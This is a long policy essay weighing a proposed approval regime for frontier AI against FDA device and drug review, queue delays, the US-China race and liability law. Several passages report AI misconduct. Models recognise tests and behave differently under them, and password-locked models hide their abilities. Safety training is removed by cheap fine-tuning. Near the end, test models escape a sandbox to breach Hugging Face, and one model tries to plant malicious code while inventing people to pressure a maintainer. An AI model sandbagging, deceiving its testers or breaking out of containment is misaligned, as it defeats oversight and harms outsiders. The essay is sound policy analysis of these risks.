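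Few makers use these plans. Almarie and colleagues found them in 16.7% of the 2024 devices, and 12 of the 86 devices (about 14%) in Innolitics' 2026 count mentioned one. One reason may be that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee when applying. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a European version, notes that makers of innovative AI often can't foresee them.

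Harrison.ai, an Australian company, asked the FDA to let a maker with one cleared radiology program sell similar ones without a new review, provided that it monitored them after sale and trained their users. *FDA says no to partial 510(k) exemption for some AI devices* (Serebrov, 2026) reported the agency's refusal in April. *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026) reports that the final order took effect on 17 September and keeps review before sale for four kinds of radiology AI. The FDA found that neither the company nor the public comments had shown that the review was unnecessary for safety and effectiveness. Sixteen days before the order took effect, Sacks had told the G20 that an FDA for AI would be a disaster.

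The 510(k) route achieves these speeds while requiring fairly little evidence. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reports that researchers had evaluated only three of more than 1,300 cleared devices for their effect on patients' health. In the 2024 group, fewer than a third of the public summaries gave both the share of sick patients the software catches and the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies as healthy. A regulator can review AI software in five months if it mostly checks whether the product resembles an earlier one. The record doesn't show how long a more thorough review would take.

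### What carries over to general-purpose models

An AI regulator could treat updates differently from new products, as the FDA does. A developer and the reviewers could agree on a list of routine changes, such as correcting factual errors or improving the model's Portuguese, and on the tests the model must still pass after each one. The developer could then make those changes at any time. A larger change might get a one-month review, and a new generation of the model a full review. This would deal with much of the difficulty Carpenter and Ezell raised about products that change every few weeks.

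The 510(k) route would not transfer well to frontier models. A frontier model is by definition more capable than most models already on sale, so its developer can hardly argue that it is equivalent to an older one. The better comparison is De Novo, which took about 11 months for one of the two devices in the 2026 count and about 16 months for the other. Change plans would not help with a new generation of models either, because nobody can list in advance the abilities that a larger training run will produce.

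Medical devices also have narrow uses. A mammography program looks for one disease, and a biopsy can show whether it was right. A general-purpose model writes essays, answers legal questions and looks for bugs in software, and reviewers could not check every use that people will find for it.

The FDA has faced this problem itself. According to The Medical Futurist, by September 2026 the agency had not authorised any device that used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. On 18 August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to review such devices, which it said may bring "unique risks". HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) explains that ordinary software tests may not suit these devices because people can ask a generative system almost anything, it can answer similar questions differently, and its performance can shift over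 time.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions in the paper, including some on AI agents and on a "competency-based" way of judging a system before sale. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That would bring the FDA closer to Sacks's position, although it could still refuse approval.

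The paper also suggests that the developer of a general-purpose model could submit a file about it to the FDA for device makers to use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the file would not authorise the model for any use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. The FDA would therefore not have to judge a general-purpose model as a whole. A regulator of frontier models would have to make that judgment, because it would be worried about what people might do with the model outside any approved use.

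### How far behind would the public be?

Two simple calculations show how review times would translate into delay. Both are illustrations with invented numbers.

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every two months and submits it for approval the same day. Every review takes the same time, every model passes, and the regulator has enough staff to review them all in parallel. If a review takes one month, the public has the newest finished model half the time and the previous one the other half, an average lag of half a generation. If a review takes ten months, the public is always five generations behind.

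In this illustration, a new model comes out every two months in both cases. Approval delays the whole series once, by the length of the review. Sacks's comparison of "years" with "two months" may give the impression that approval would instead reduce the flow to one new model every few years.

A lag of five generations is still large. At the 142-day median for AI devices in 2025, the public would be a little over two generations behind, and at the pace of the two De Novo devices it would be five to eight behind. A one-month review, the length of the window in the US order of June 2026, would cause a much shorter lag. Assuming that every model passes also makes approval look faster than it would be. If a model failed and needed two more months of work, its successor would already have finished its first review by the time the failed model was ready for a second.

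### When does a regulator become a DMV?

The first illustration assumed that no model ever waits for a reviewer. Sacks's comparison with the DMV assumes the opposite, a "long queue" of finished models. Queueing theory gives a simple formula for this. If models arrive at random, the length of each review varies at random around an average, and one team takes them in order, then:

average time from submission to decision = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

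Capacity is the number of models the team could review in a month if it were never idle, and arrivals are the number that developers submit in an average month. The formula holds only if capacity is larger than arrivals, and it describes the long-run average. Suppose developers submit three models a month:

| Capacity (models a month) | Average review alone | Average time including the queue | Share of time the team is busy |
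|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 days | 10 days | 50% |
| 4 | 7.5 days | 1 month | 75% |
| 3.2 | About 9 days | 5 months | 94% |

The reviews in the last row take only about four days longer than those in the first, but the total wait is 15 times as long. A team that can complete 3.2 reviews a month has almost no slack, so each unusually slow case delays everyone behind it, and the team rarely has time to catch up. If capacity fell to three a month or fewer, the queue would grow without limit.

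A government could cut the average wait from five months to one by raising capacity by a quarter, from 3.2 models a month to 4. It could instead cut the wait to 25 days, with no extra staff, by requiring approval for only two of the three monthly models. An agency that kept every reviewer busy might therefore look efficient while leaving developers with long waits.

The formula could overestimate or underestimate the wait. If every review took exactly the same amount of time, the five-month wait would fall to about 2.7 months. But AI companies tend to release models in response to each other's releases, and models that arrive in bunches wait longer than models that arrive at random. The formula also ignores deadlines after which a developer could go ahead.

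The FDA's history supports both sides. According to an archived FDA page, backlogs of drug applications built up when the agency had fewer resources, and it eliminated them in the first few years after Congress let it charge fees in 1992. So a regulator with a DMV-like queue can clear it with more money, and companies that spend billions of dollars on AI could afford similar fees.

Finding qualified staff may be harder. The consultancy BCG found a median clearance time of 133 days for AI devices, against 106 for comparable devices without AI. Industry executives and FDA sources partly attributed this to a shortage of staff who could review software. Sending applications to outside reviewers cut the median from 114 days to 29 for devices without AI, but only from 134 to 115 for AI devices. In 2025, however, the averages were close, at 150 days for AI devices by Innolitics' count and 146 for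 all cleared devices by 510k Database's. A frontier AI regulator would need rarer skills than the FDA does, and would compete with AI companies for the same small group of people.

Sacks is right that an approval agency could become as slow as a DMV, and it probably would if the law gave it a broad scope and a small budget. But approval doesn't have to create a queue, and a legislature can anticipate the danger when it sets the agency's scope and funding.

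### Can anyone test a model well enough to approve it?

Reviewers would not know what they were approving, which is a better objection than speed. A drug is a fixed compound, but a model's behaviour shifts with tuning, prompts and connected tools, as Just Security concedes. Even a fast review would be of little use if its findings no longer held the week after release.

Medicines do change a little. In fiscal year 2024, drug companies asked the FDA to approve 1,411 manufacturing changes in advance, and the agency aimed to decide on each within four months. The companies reported another 1,796 changes that did not need advance approval. But the compound stays the same, so the original trials remain good evidence about it.

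Evidence about an AI model can go out of date much faster. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests, but in 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of that training by fine-tuning the model on ten examples, for less than $0.20. A buyer would not have noticed any change to the product. A model that fails at a task alone may also succeed once it has a search engine, a code editor and several attempts. A regulator could require tests with good tools and with the safeguards removed, which would give a better idea of the worst case, but it can't test with tools that don't exist yet.

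Testers also have no agreed way to measure many harms. They can count a model's correct answers to questions about virology, but estimating the chance of an epidemic from that count is mostly guesswork. In response, Just Security proposes basing approval only on a model's cyber ability, which it considers easier to determine than whether the model could help build a bioweapon or encourage self-harm.

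This is a good reply, but it works better for showing that a model has an ability than for showing that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a test network, it clearly has the ability. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, may have been given too little time or poor instructions, or may have held back.

That last possibility is now plausible, because models can often tell when somebody is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. Models have become much more capable since then, so the gap has probably narrowed or closed.

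Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, as Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, covert actions became less common as it increased and more common as it decreased. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

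In a test of behaviour, testers check whether a model would deceive or disobey its users, and a model that recognises the test can pass by behaving well until it is over. In a test of ability, the model can only fake failure, and testers have some defence against that. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples was often enough to bring back the hidden ability without the password. These models hid abilities because researchers had trained them to, so the method might work less well on a capable model that resisted the further training.

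A reviewer could reasonably certify that skilled testers with good tools spent a few weeks trying to get a model to break into well-defended networks and failed, but not that the model is safe. Even that certificate should expire, because better tools may make the same model a capable attacker a year later.

A model that does show hacking ability is harder to judge. The skill that lets it break into a hospital's computers also lets it find flaws for the hospital to fix, so refusing approval would deny that skill to defenders as well. Reviewers would then have to check whether the developer can restrict access to trusted users, spot attackers and withstand attempts to trick the model. Tests of these safeguards are less clear-cut than tests of ability and take longer, because attackers keep finding new tricks. A cyber review could probably clear a harmless model within a month, but for a dangerous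 one the reviewers would need either to take more time or to accept a greater risk of being wrong.

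## Would approval hold back innovation and help rivals?

A reviewer can err by approving a harmful product (wrongful release) or by holding back a good one (wrongful delay). Asking for more evidence makes wrongful release rarer and wrongful delay more common. Sacks warned that approval would slow innovation, shut out new companies and help China, which are all harms of wrongful delay.

### Why regulators fear wrongful release more

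People harmed by a drug that should not have been released are easy to identify. Newspapers printed photographs of the children whom thalidomide had injured. But if a patient dies of heart disease the year before a better heart drug goes on sale, the family has no reason to blame the FDA. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, complained that Congress had held countless hearings on drugs the agency had approved and, as far as he could find, none on its failure to approve one. An official under this pressure can protect their career by asking for another study, even if more people die during the delay than the study saves.

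Regulators can also face pressure to approve products faster. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and later that month the agency issued new rules to speed up work on treatments for life-threatening diseases. These patients knew exactly what they were waiting for, as AI developers would. A company with a finished model on hold would have investors, lobbyists and test scores to show the public what it was missing. An AI regulator would therefore probably be less biased towards caution than the FDA, and might even be biased towards release.

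### What the 1962 drug law cost

The best-known attempt to measure wrongful delay is a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman. To estimate how many new drugs American companies would have introduced if Congress had not tightened the law in 1962, he built a statistical model that predicted the number from the size of the drug market in earlier years. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critique of the agency, explains that the model matched the years before 1962 well and predicted about 41 new drugs a year afterwards. Companies actually introduced about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

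Peltzman used sales figures to test whether the 25 drugs lost each year were useless, in which case losing them would do no harm. If doctors before 1962 had often prescribed worthless drugs, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors learned from experience, and the new law should have reduced the waste. He found little sign of either. He concluded that the law hurt patients about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

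His critics questioned whether the law caused the fall. The 1950s had been an unusually good decade for drug discovery, and companies may have used up the easier ideas. Thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more careful with or without the law. FDA officials also argued that the number of important new drugs had fallen less than the total number of new drugs, which included many minor variations on existing ones.

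Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas addressed part of this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain. For most of the 1960s, Britain did not legally require proof that a drug worked, but its companies faced the same scientific difficulties. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the decade and about threefold in Britain. On that comparison, roughly half of the American fall would have happened anyway, and regulation probably caused much of the rest. Peltzman was right that the law reduced innovation but probably overstated how much.

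Most of the cost came from the evidence the law required. Trials are a large part of the cost of developing a new drug, so requiring more of them can make many drugs unprofitable. A few weeks of cyber tests would add little to the cost of training a frontier model. But if a regulator required proof that each model did more good than harm, with months of studies on real users, AI developers might well respond as drug companies did after 1962.

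### What happened when reviews got faster

After Congress let the FDA charge fees in 1992, review times for new drugs fell from more than two years to a little over one within a decade. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the earlier sales gave patients the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons took away about 56,000 years of life, which they considered an extreme upper bound on the harm from faster reviews. Even on that assumption, the gain to patients was more than twice the harm.

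Deadlines may have made drug reviews less reliable. Also in 2008, Daniel Carpenter (whose doubts about an FDA for AI appeared earlier) and two colleagues compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The pre-deadline drugs were more likely to leave the market later for safety reasons or to need a severe new warning. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, an AI law with a 30-day limit should let reviewers extend it in difficult cases. Otherwise, they may rush to approve the models they understand least.

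*Peltzman Revisited* looks at two later cases. The FDA lowered barriers to generic drugs (cheap copies of drugs whose patents have expired) after Congress renewed a fee law in 2017. More manufacturers entered the market and prices fell, and consumers gained more from this than they lost from the weaker incentive to invent new drugs. The paper also finds that accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". The FDA authorised the first of those vaccines three weeks after the company applied, though it still had a veto and still waited for a large trial.

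This evidence supports Sacks's point that delay can do great harm that few people notice. It is weaker support for abolishing review, because the studies mostly compare stricter or slower approval with looser or faster approval.

### How strict should a reviewer be?

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates how strict drug approval should be. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass by luck. A lower threshold lets through fewer useless drugs but rejects more good ones, unless the company recruits more patients. The paper estimates the harm from each kind of error, using data on how much death and disability different diseases cause in the United States, and looks for the threshold with the lowest expected harm.

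The working paper *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* puts the best threshold for pancreatic cancer at 27.9%, more than ten times the standard 2.5%. It finds the standard too strict in this case because patients with a deadly disease and no good treatment lose little by trying a drug that may not work. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it puts the best threshold below 2.5%, so the standard is too lenient.

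The same reasoning suggests that an AI regulator should not treat every model alike. A model that finds software flaws for hospitals to fix may justify more risk than one that writes slightly better advertisements. But a drug's harms and benefits fall mostly on the same patients, while an AI-assisted cyberattack may harm people who never used the model. Even a large benefit to the model's users does little to justify harm to those people.

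### Could approval increase demand?

Approval might also help an industry by making its products trustworthy. George Akerlof showed in 1970 how a market can shrink when sellers know more than buyers. People who can't tell a good used car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling, average quality drops and buyers offer still less. Carpenter has argued that FDA approval prevents something similar in medicine by giving doctors the confidence to prescribe new drugs they couldn't test themselves.

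Nobody has measured this effect well, because every rich country requires approval for new drugs and so there is no comparable market without it. Peltzman's sales data are some evidence against it, because doctors did not seem to value new drugs much more after 1962. The evidence from AI is also mixed. Hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots that no official had approved, but a bank or hospital has more to lose from a bad one.

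Public opinion may also matter. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution cites a Stanford survey in which 84% of Chinese people were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. He partly blames AI companies for frightening Americans with talk of lost jobs and worse. Official approval could calm some of that fear, but it could also reinforce it by implying that AI is dangerous.

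Even if buyers want an independent judgment, a voluntary certificate could supply it. A hospital could insist on certified models while hobbyists used anything they liked. The argument from trust therefore supports certification better than it supports a ban on releasing uncertified models. The case for a ban has to rest on harm to people who have no say in which model somebody else uses.

### When would a review be worth the wait?

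A simple calculation shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose a review delays a model by D months, and society loses B dollars of benefit in each of them. The cost of the review is then B × D. Without a review, the model has a probability p of causing serious harm of size H. The review prevents that harm with probability q, so its expected benefit is p × q × H. The review pays if its benefit is larger than its cost, which means:

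p > (B × D) / (q × H)

The figures in this table are invented.

| Case | Benefit lost a month (B) | Delay (D) | Chance review works (q) | Harm (H) | Review pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short review | $1 billion | 1 month | 0.5 | $100 billion | 2% |
| Long review | $1 billion | 10 months | 0.5 | $100 billion | 20% |
| Short review, smaller harm | $1 billion | 1 month | 0.5 | $10 billion | 20% |
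| Short review, poor tests | $1 billion | 1 month | 0.1 | $100 billion | 10% |
| Long review, larger harm | $1 billion | 10 months | 0.5 | $1 trillion | 2% |

In the first row, a one-month review is worth it if the model has more than a 2% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. For a ten-month review, the chance has to exceed 20%, and few people would put it that high for an ordinary new model. So Sacks's objection is much stronger against an FDA-length review than against a one-month one. Poor tests also raise the threshold, because the delay then brings little protection.

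B should be the new model's advantage over the one people already have. A month's wait does little harm if last quarter's model does nearly everything the new one does, but people could die because of the wait if the new model is the first that can design a certain kind of medicine.

The formula also supports screening. If the average model has a 0.5% chance of causing the $100 billion harm, a month's review of every model would not be worth the delay. But suppose a two-day test could identify the most dangerous tenth of models, and these carried all of the risk. Each would then have a 5% chance of causing the harm, well above the 2% threshold, so a month's review of those models would be worthwhile. The rest could go on sale after two days.

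The calculation leaves out harmless models that reviewers block by mistake, so it understates wrongful delay. It also leaves out models that companies decide not to build because they expect a slow review, which is the effect Peltzman tried to measure. But it also omits a benefit of review, because developers may take more care when they know that somebody will check, even if the reviewers catch nothing.

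The formula also treats all losses as money, no matter who suffers them or whether anyone can repair them. It puts deaths in an epidemic on the same scale as a month of lost sales, from which a company can recover. Valuing lives in dollars, as regulators do, makes H larger but doesn't solve the problem. At $10 million a life, an event that killed a billion people would cost $10 quadrillion, and a one-month review would be worth its cost if the model had more than a one-in-five-million chance of causing the event. Nobody can estimate a probability that small. Supporters of approval could use such a calculation to justify almost any delay, and opponents could reject it by calling the chance zero. The formula is most useful for harms that are serious but familiar enough to estimate, such as a cyberattack that closes a country's hospitals for a week.

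### Would Meta and Google have got through?

IANS's *US rejects ‘FDA for AI’ at G20* (2026) quotes Sacks as describing a "bureaucratic maze." The main proposals cover developers of very large AI models, so neither Google in 1998 nor Facebook in 2004 would have had to enter it. Even a law covering every technology company with more than $500 million in revenue, one of the thresholds in Anthropic's framework, would not have applied to Google until 2003 or Facebook until 2009, when each was about five years old and could afford lawyers. Today both are among the companies that such laws are meant to cover.

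A better example for Sacks is xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ computing operations to train Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. A company less than two years old had therefore passed the 10²⁶ threshold in several of the bills in Congress, but it had also raised about $12 billion. Thresholds based on computing power do apply to new companies, but only to those that can pay for a training run that large.

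A rule based on what a model can do would also reach small developers. Just Security's proposed cyber review would apply to any model that crosses the government's threshold, so two students who trained a small but very good hacking model would need approval. Exempting them because they are small would make little sense, since the harm from an attack doesn't depend on the developer's size. The premise about founders applies best to this version of approval, which also has the strongest safety case.

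Approval could also delay start-ups that only use other companies' models. Most would never apply for approval themselves, but they would have to wait whenever their model's supplier did. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) reports that founders and investors at a technology conference in San Francisco in October welcomed the White House's hands-off approach. They have an interest in light regulation, but they also know their own costs.

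### Does approval protect established companies?

Approval usually costs a small company more, relative to its size, than a large one. If a start-up spends $3 million a month and has to wait ten months before its first sale, it needs another $30 million from investors. An established company can fund the wait with sales of its older products. It also has staff who know the reviewers and have been through the process before.

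Evidence from medical devices mostly supports the claim that approval holds back innovation. Ariel Dora Stern found in 2017 that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited about seven months longer than those that followed, and that small firms were less likely to go first. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Parker Rogers studied cases where the FDA moved a type of device into a less strict category. New companies entered the market, prices for procedures using the devices fell, and inventors produced more and better technology than they did for comparable devices. The gains were largest among small and inexperienced firms, and serious injuries did not measurably increase.

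Rogers's result is probably the best evidence for Sacks's premise about founders. But the FDA relaxes its rules for devices that it already understands and considers fairly safe, so the result doesn't show that injuries would also stay level if regulators relaxed control of the most dangerous devices.

Sacks suspects the leading AI companies of wanting this protection. According to Constantin, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI in September to stop pretending that antitrust law must be suspended "so you can form a cartel". An approval process could help a few large firms slow down together, especially if they helped write the tests.

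Supporters reply that the rules can exempt small firms, and that a small firm may benefit from approval. A hospital that has never heard of a start-up might still buy from it if an official tester had passed its model. But exemptions give a company just below a threshold a reason to stay there or to sell itself to a larger competitor that already complies. Congress could weaken this incentive by increasing the duties in steps, as the FRONTIER Act does.

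### How far ahead of China is the United States?

Sacks claimed on Fox Business in June that the US led China by six to nine months, and most estimates roughly agree. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models took an average of seven months to reach the same level, with a range of four to 14 months. Wang also put the US lead at six to nine months in November 2026.

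CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, measured the gap between American and Chinese models in the spring. It estimated each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which models solved which tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, performed about as well as an American model from eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale, the odds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would solve a given task were about 12 times those of DeepSeek V4.

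DeepSeek's own choice of tests suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI had picked its tests in advance and included some that the public can't see. *How far behind are open models?* similarly found that open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, were eight to ten months behind the best closed models on private tests but only four to six months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably more accurate.

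The lead may have shrunk since then. In September, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quoted Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, calling the gap "narrow and fragile". Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) says Kimi took 93 days to match a level that an American model had reached first. Kimi was still 11 or 12 points behind the leading closed models on that index.

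Other evidence suggests that the US lead could grow again. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China and that this gap is widening. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that chip controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

### Would a review give the lead away?

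If American models were seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and only the American models had to wait a month for approval, the US lead in publicly available models would shrink to six months. It would not keep shrinking each year, because every model would be delayed by the same amount. With a ten-month review, Chinese companies would be selling models three months ahead of any that Americans were allowed to sell. Sacks's warning is therefore right about an approval process as slow as the FDA's, but it applies to a short one only if the United States needs all seven months of its lead.

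The calculation concerns products on sale. If a rule covered only release, an American company could still use its unreleased model to write code and develop the next one, and the government could use it too. A delay would therefore affect exports and revenue before it affected research. But revenue pays for computing power, so a long delay would eventually slow research too.

Waiting might also slow China down a little. Chinese companies have kept up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. They can do this only once they have access to the stronger model. If Chinese progress depended entirely on distillation, a month's delay in American releases would hold back both countries and leave the lead unchanged. But Chinese companies also do a lot of original work, so the delay would probably shrink the American lead by less than a month.

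The risk of losing foreign customers is a better reason to worry. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that Chinese progress had made the administration more eager to keep other countries using American technology. A Brazilian company that builds its systems on a Chinese model during a ten-month American delay may not switch back. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) made much the same argument in June against the Trump administration's own limits on releases, saying they threatened to hand Chinese rivals a victory.

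### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models are a bigger problem for approval than the race is. A US agency could refuse to approve an American model that is good at breaking into computers, but it could not stop a Chinese company from publishing an equally good one for anyone to download. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. A refusal would therefore give defenders a few months to fix the flaws that such a model finds.

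Suppose the $100 billion harm is equally likely to occur at any time in the two years after release, and that an open-weight model with the same abilities appears after six months. Blocking the American model then prevents only a quarter as much harm as it otherwise would. This lowers q from 0.5 to 0.125 and raises the break-even threshold for a one-month review from 2% to 8%.

Chinese models may lag behind American ones for longer in dangerous abilities than in general ones. In July the British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which included a test of whether models could turn a known flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability,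 study shows* (Shen, 2026). A review limited to cyber ability would have protected people for longer than the general gap suggests.

Moonshot then narrowed the difference, but tried to limit how far. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company found the model got better at hacking as its training grew, though no one had aimed for that. Before publishing the weights, Moonshot removed security material from two stages of training. On a set of attack tasks involving recently disclosed flaws in real software, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% within three attempts, and the published version solved 81%. That is still a high score for a model that anyone can download. Moonshot posted the weights on 4 November, the deadline it had set in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

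Moonshot justified the release by saying that it did not want open weights to push hacking ability beyond what already existed, and that K3.1 Pro was weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. If Moonshot follows that principle, delaying American closed models would also delay Chinese open ones. But the policy is voluntary and based on Moonshot's own tests, and another developer could ignore it.

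The US government has other ways to act against foreign models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, officials have considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. They have also considered trade restrictions and an official warning against using the models. These measures could keep a Chinese model out of banks and government offices, but they would not affect a criminal who has already downloaded it.

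Open-weight models are the hardest to correct after release, which is a reason to review them first. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap a great deal, so holding back American open models would send many users to Chinese ones. Thresholds based on computing power would not solve this. Epoch AI estimates that several leading Chinese open-weight models of 2025 took less than 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a twentieth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the American bills.

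A regulator could instead ask whether an American open-weight model is more dangerous than those people can already download. If it isn't, blocking it would protect almost nobody, and the regulator could clear it in days. The case for a longer review is strong when the model is more dangerous, because nobody can recall it after release. However, this standard would loosen every time a foreign developer published a more dangerous model, even if nobody had ever judged that model safe.

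## Are existing laws and later correction enough?

US law at least partly addresses all six harms on Sacks's list. It deals less well with harms he left out, including the ones that most worry supporters of approval. His other claim, that governments can regulate products once they understand their effects, holds up best for harms that are small or easy to reverse.

### How US law handles the six harms

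Fraud is the simplest case, because lying to people for money is illegal with or without AI. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed its purchases when workers in the Philippines did most of them by hand. Fraud laws also apply to a swindler who uses AI to imitate the voice of a victim's relative, but they rarely apply to the company whose software made the imitation, unless it knew what the swindler was doing.

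Federal law also bans discrimination in hiring, lending and housing, whether a person or a program makes the decision. In May 2025 a federal court in California let Derek Mobley invite other job applicants over 40 to join his age-discrimination suit against Workday, whose software screens applications. But a month earlier President Trump had told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral-looking rules that hurt one group more than others. Complaints about algorithms often involve such rules, so victims may have to bring them without the government's help.

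Privacy law has the most gaps. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, only laws for particular kinds of data, such as medical records, and state laws that vary. Clearview AI collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet without asking anyone. In March 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave the people in its database a 23% stake in the company, because Clearview could not afford a large cash payment.

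People hurt by a defective product can sue its maker, but courts have often held that software is not a product. That may be changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

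In a 2025 copyright settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading their books from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the settlement did not compensate authors for training.

The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. It is aimed at platforms and the people who publish the images. When the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in January 2026 over sexualised images of her that its chatbot Grok had produced, she relied on older law, including the law on defective products.

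NetChoice (2023), a trade group for technology companies, made much the same argument three years before Sacks, with a table that matched each harm to a law or an agency. For deepfakes, it relied on civil suits and state laws against revenge porn, which Congress later decided were not enough. This history supports Sacks's claim that existing law is sufficient less than it supports his claim that governments can regulate later.

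### Misuse that kills many people

Suppose someone uses an AI model to help make a virus that kills thousands of people. Courts can punish the attacker under criminal law, but it is much less clear whether the victims' families could win compensation from the developer. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that AI developers already have the same general duty as everyone else to take reasonable care not to injure others. But courts usually hold a developer responsible for harm caused by a third party only if the misuse was foreseeable.

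AI companies have warned about such misuse so often that they would struggle to call it unforeseeable. Some courts might protect them anyway, as some have protected gun manufacturers. Judges also sometimes limit a company's liability when the total would be enormous. The families would have to show that the model made a difference, which would be hard if the attacker also used textbooks and search engines. A final judgment could take years.

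### Two attacks that began as tests

Two incidents in July 2026 exposed other weaknesses in the law because, in both, AI models attacked outsiders during testing without anyone telling them to.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and had cut the models off from the internet, except for a route for installing software. The models used a previously unknown flaw in that route to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently after inferring that it held the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's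 *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, ran seven models on a hacking challenge a total of 122 times, with filters off and internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions against real people and organisations, spread across ten of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

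Hacking is a crime, but the main federal law against it, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) notes that no court has decided how to apply that requirement when an AI system breaks in by itself. It suggests using a clause about people who intentionally enter a computer without permission and "recklessly" cause damage. Switching off a hacking model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to the outside could well be reckless, but the clause still requires the entry itself to be intentional. A company that thought its model was safely contained did not intend it to enter anyone's computers. The paper also cites the 1991 appeal of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program did more damage than he expected, but Morris released it on purpose.

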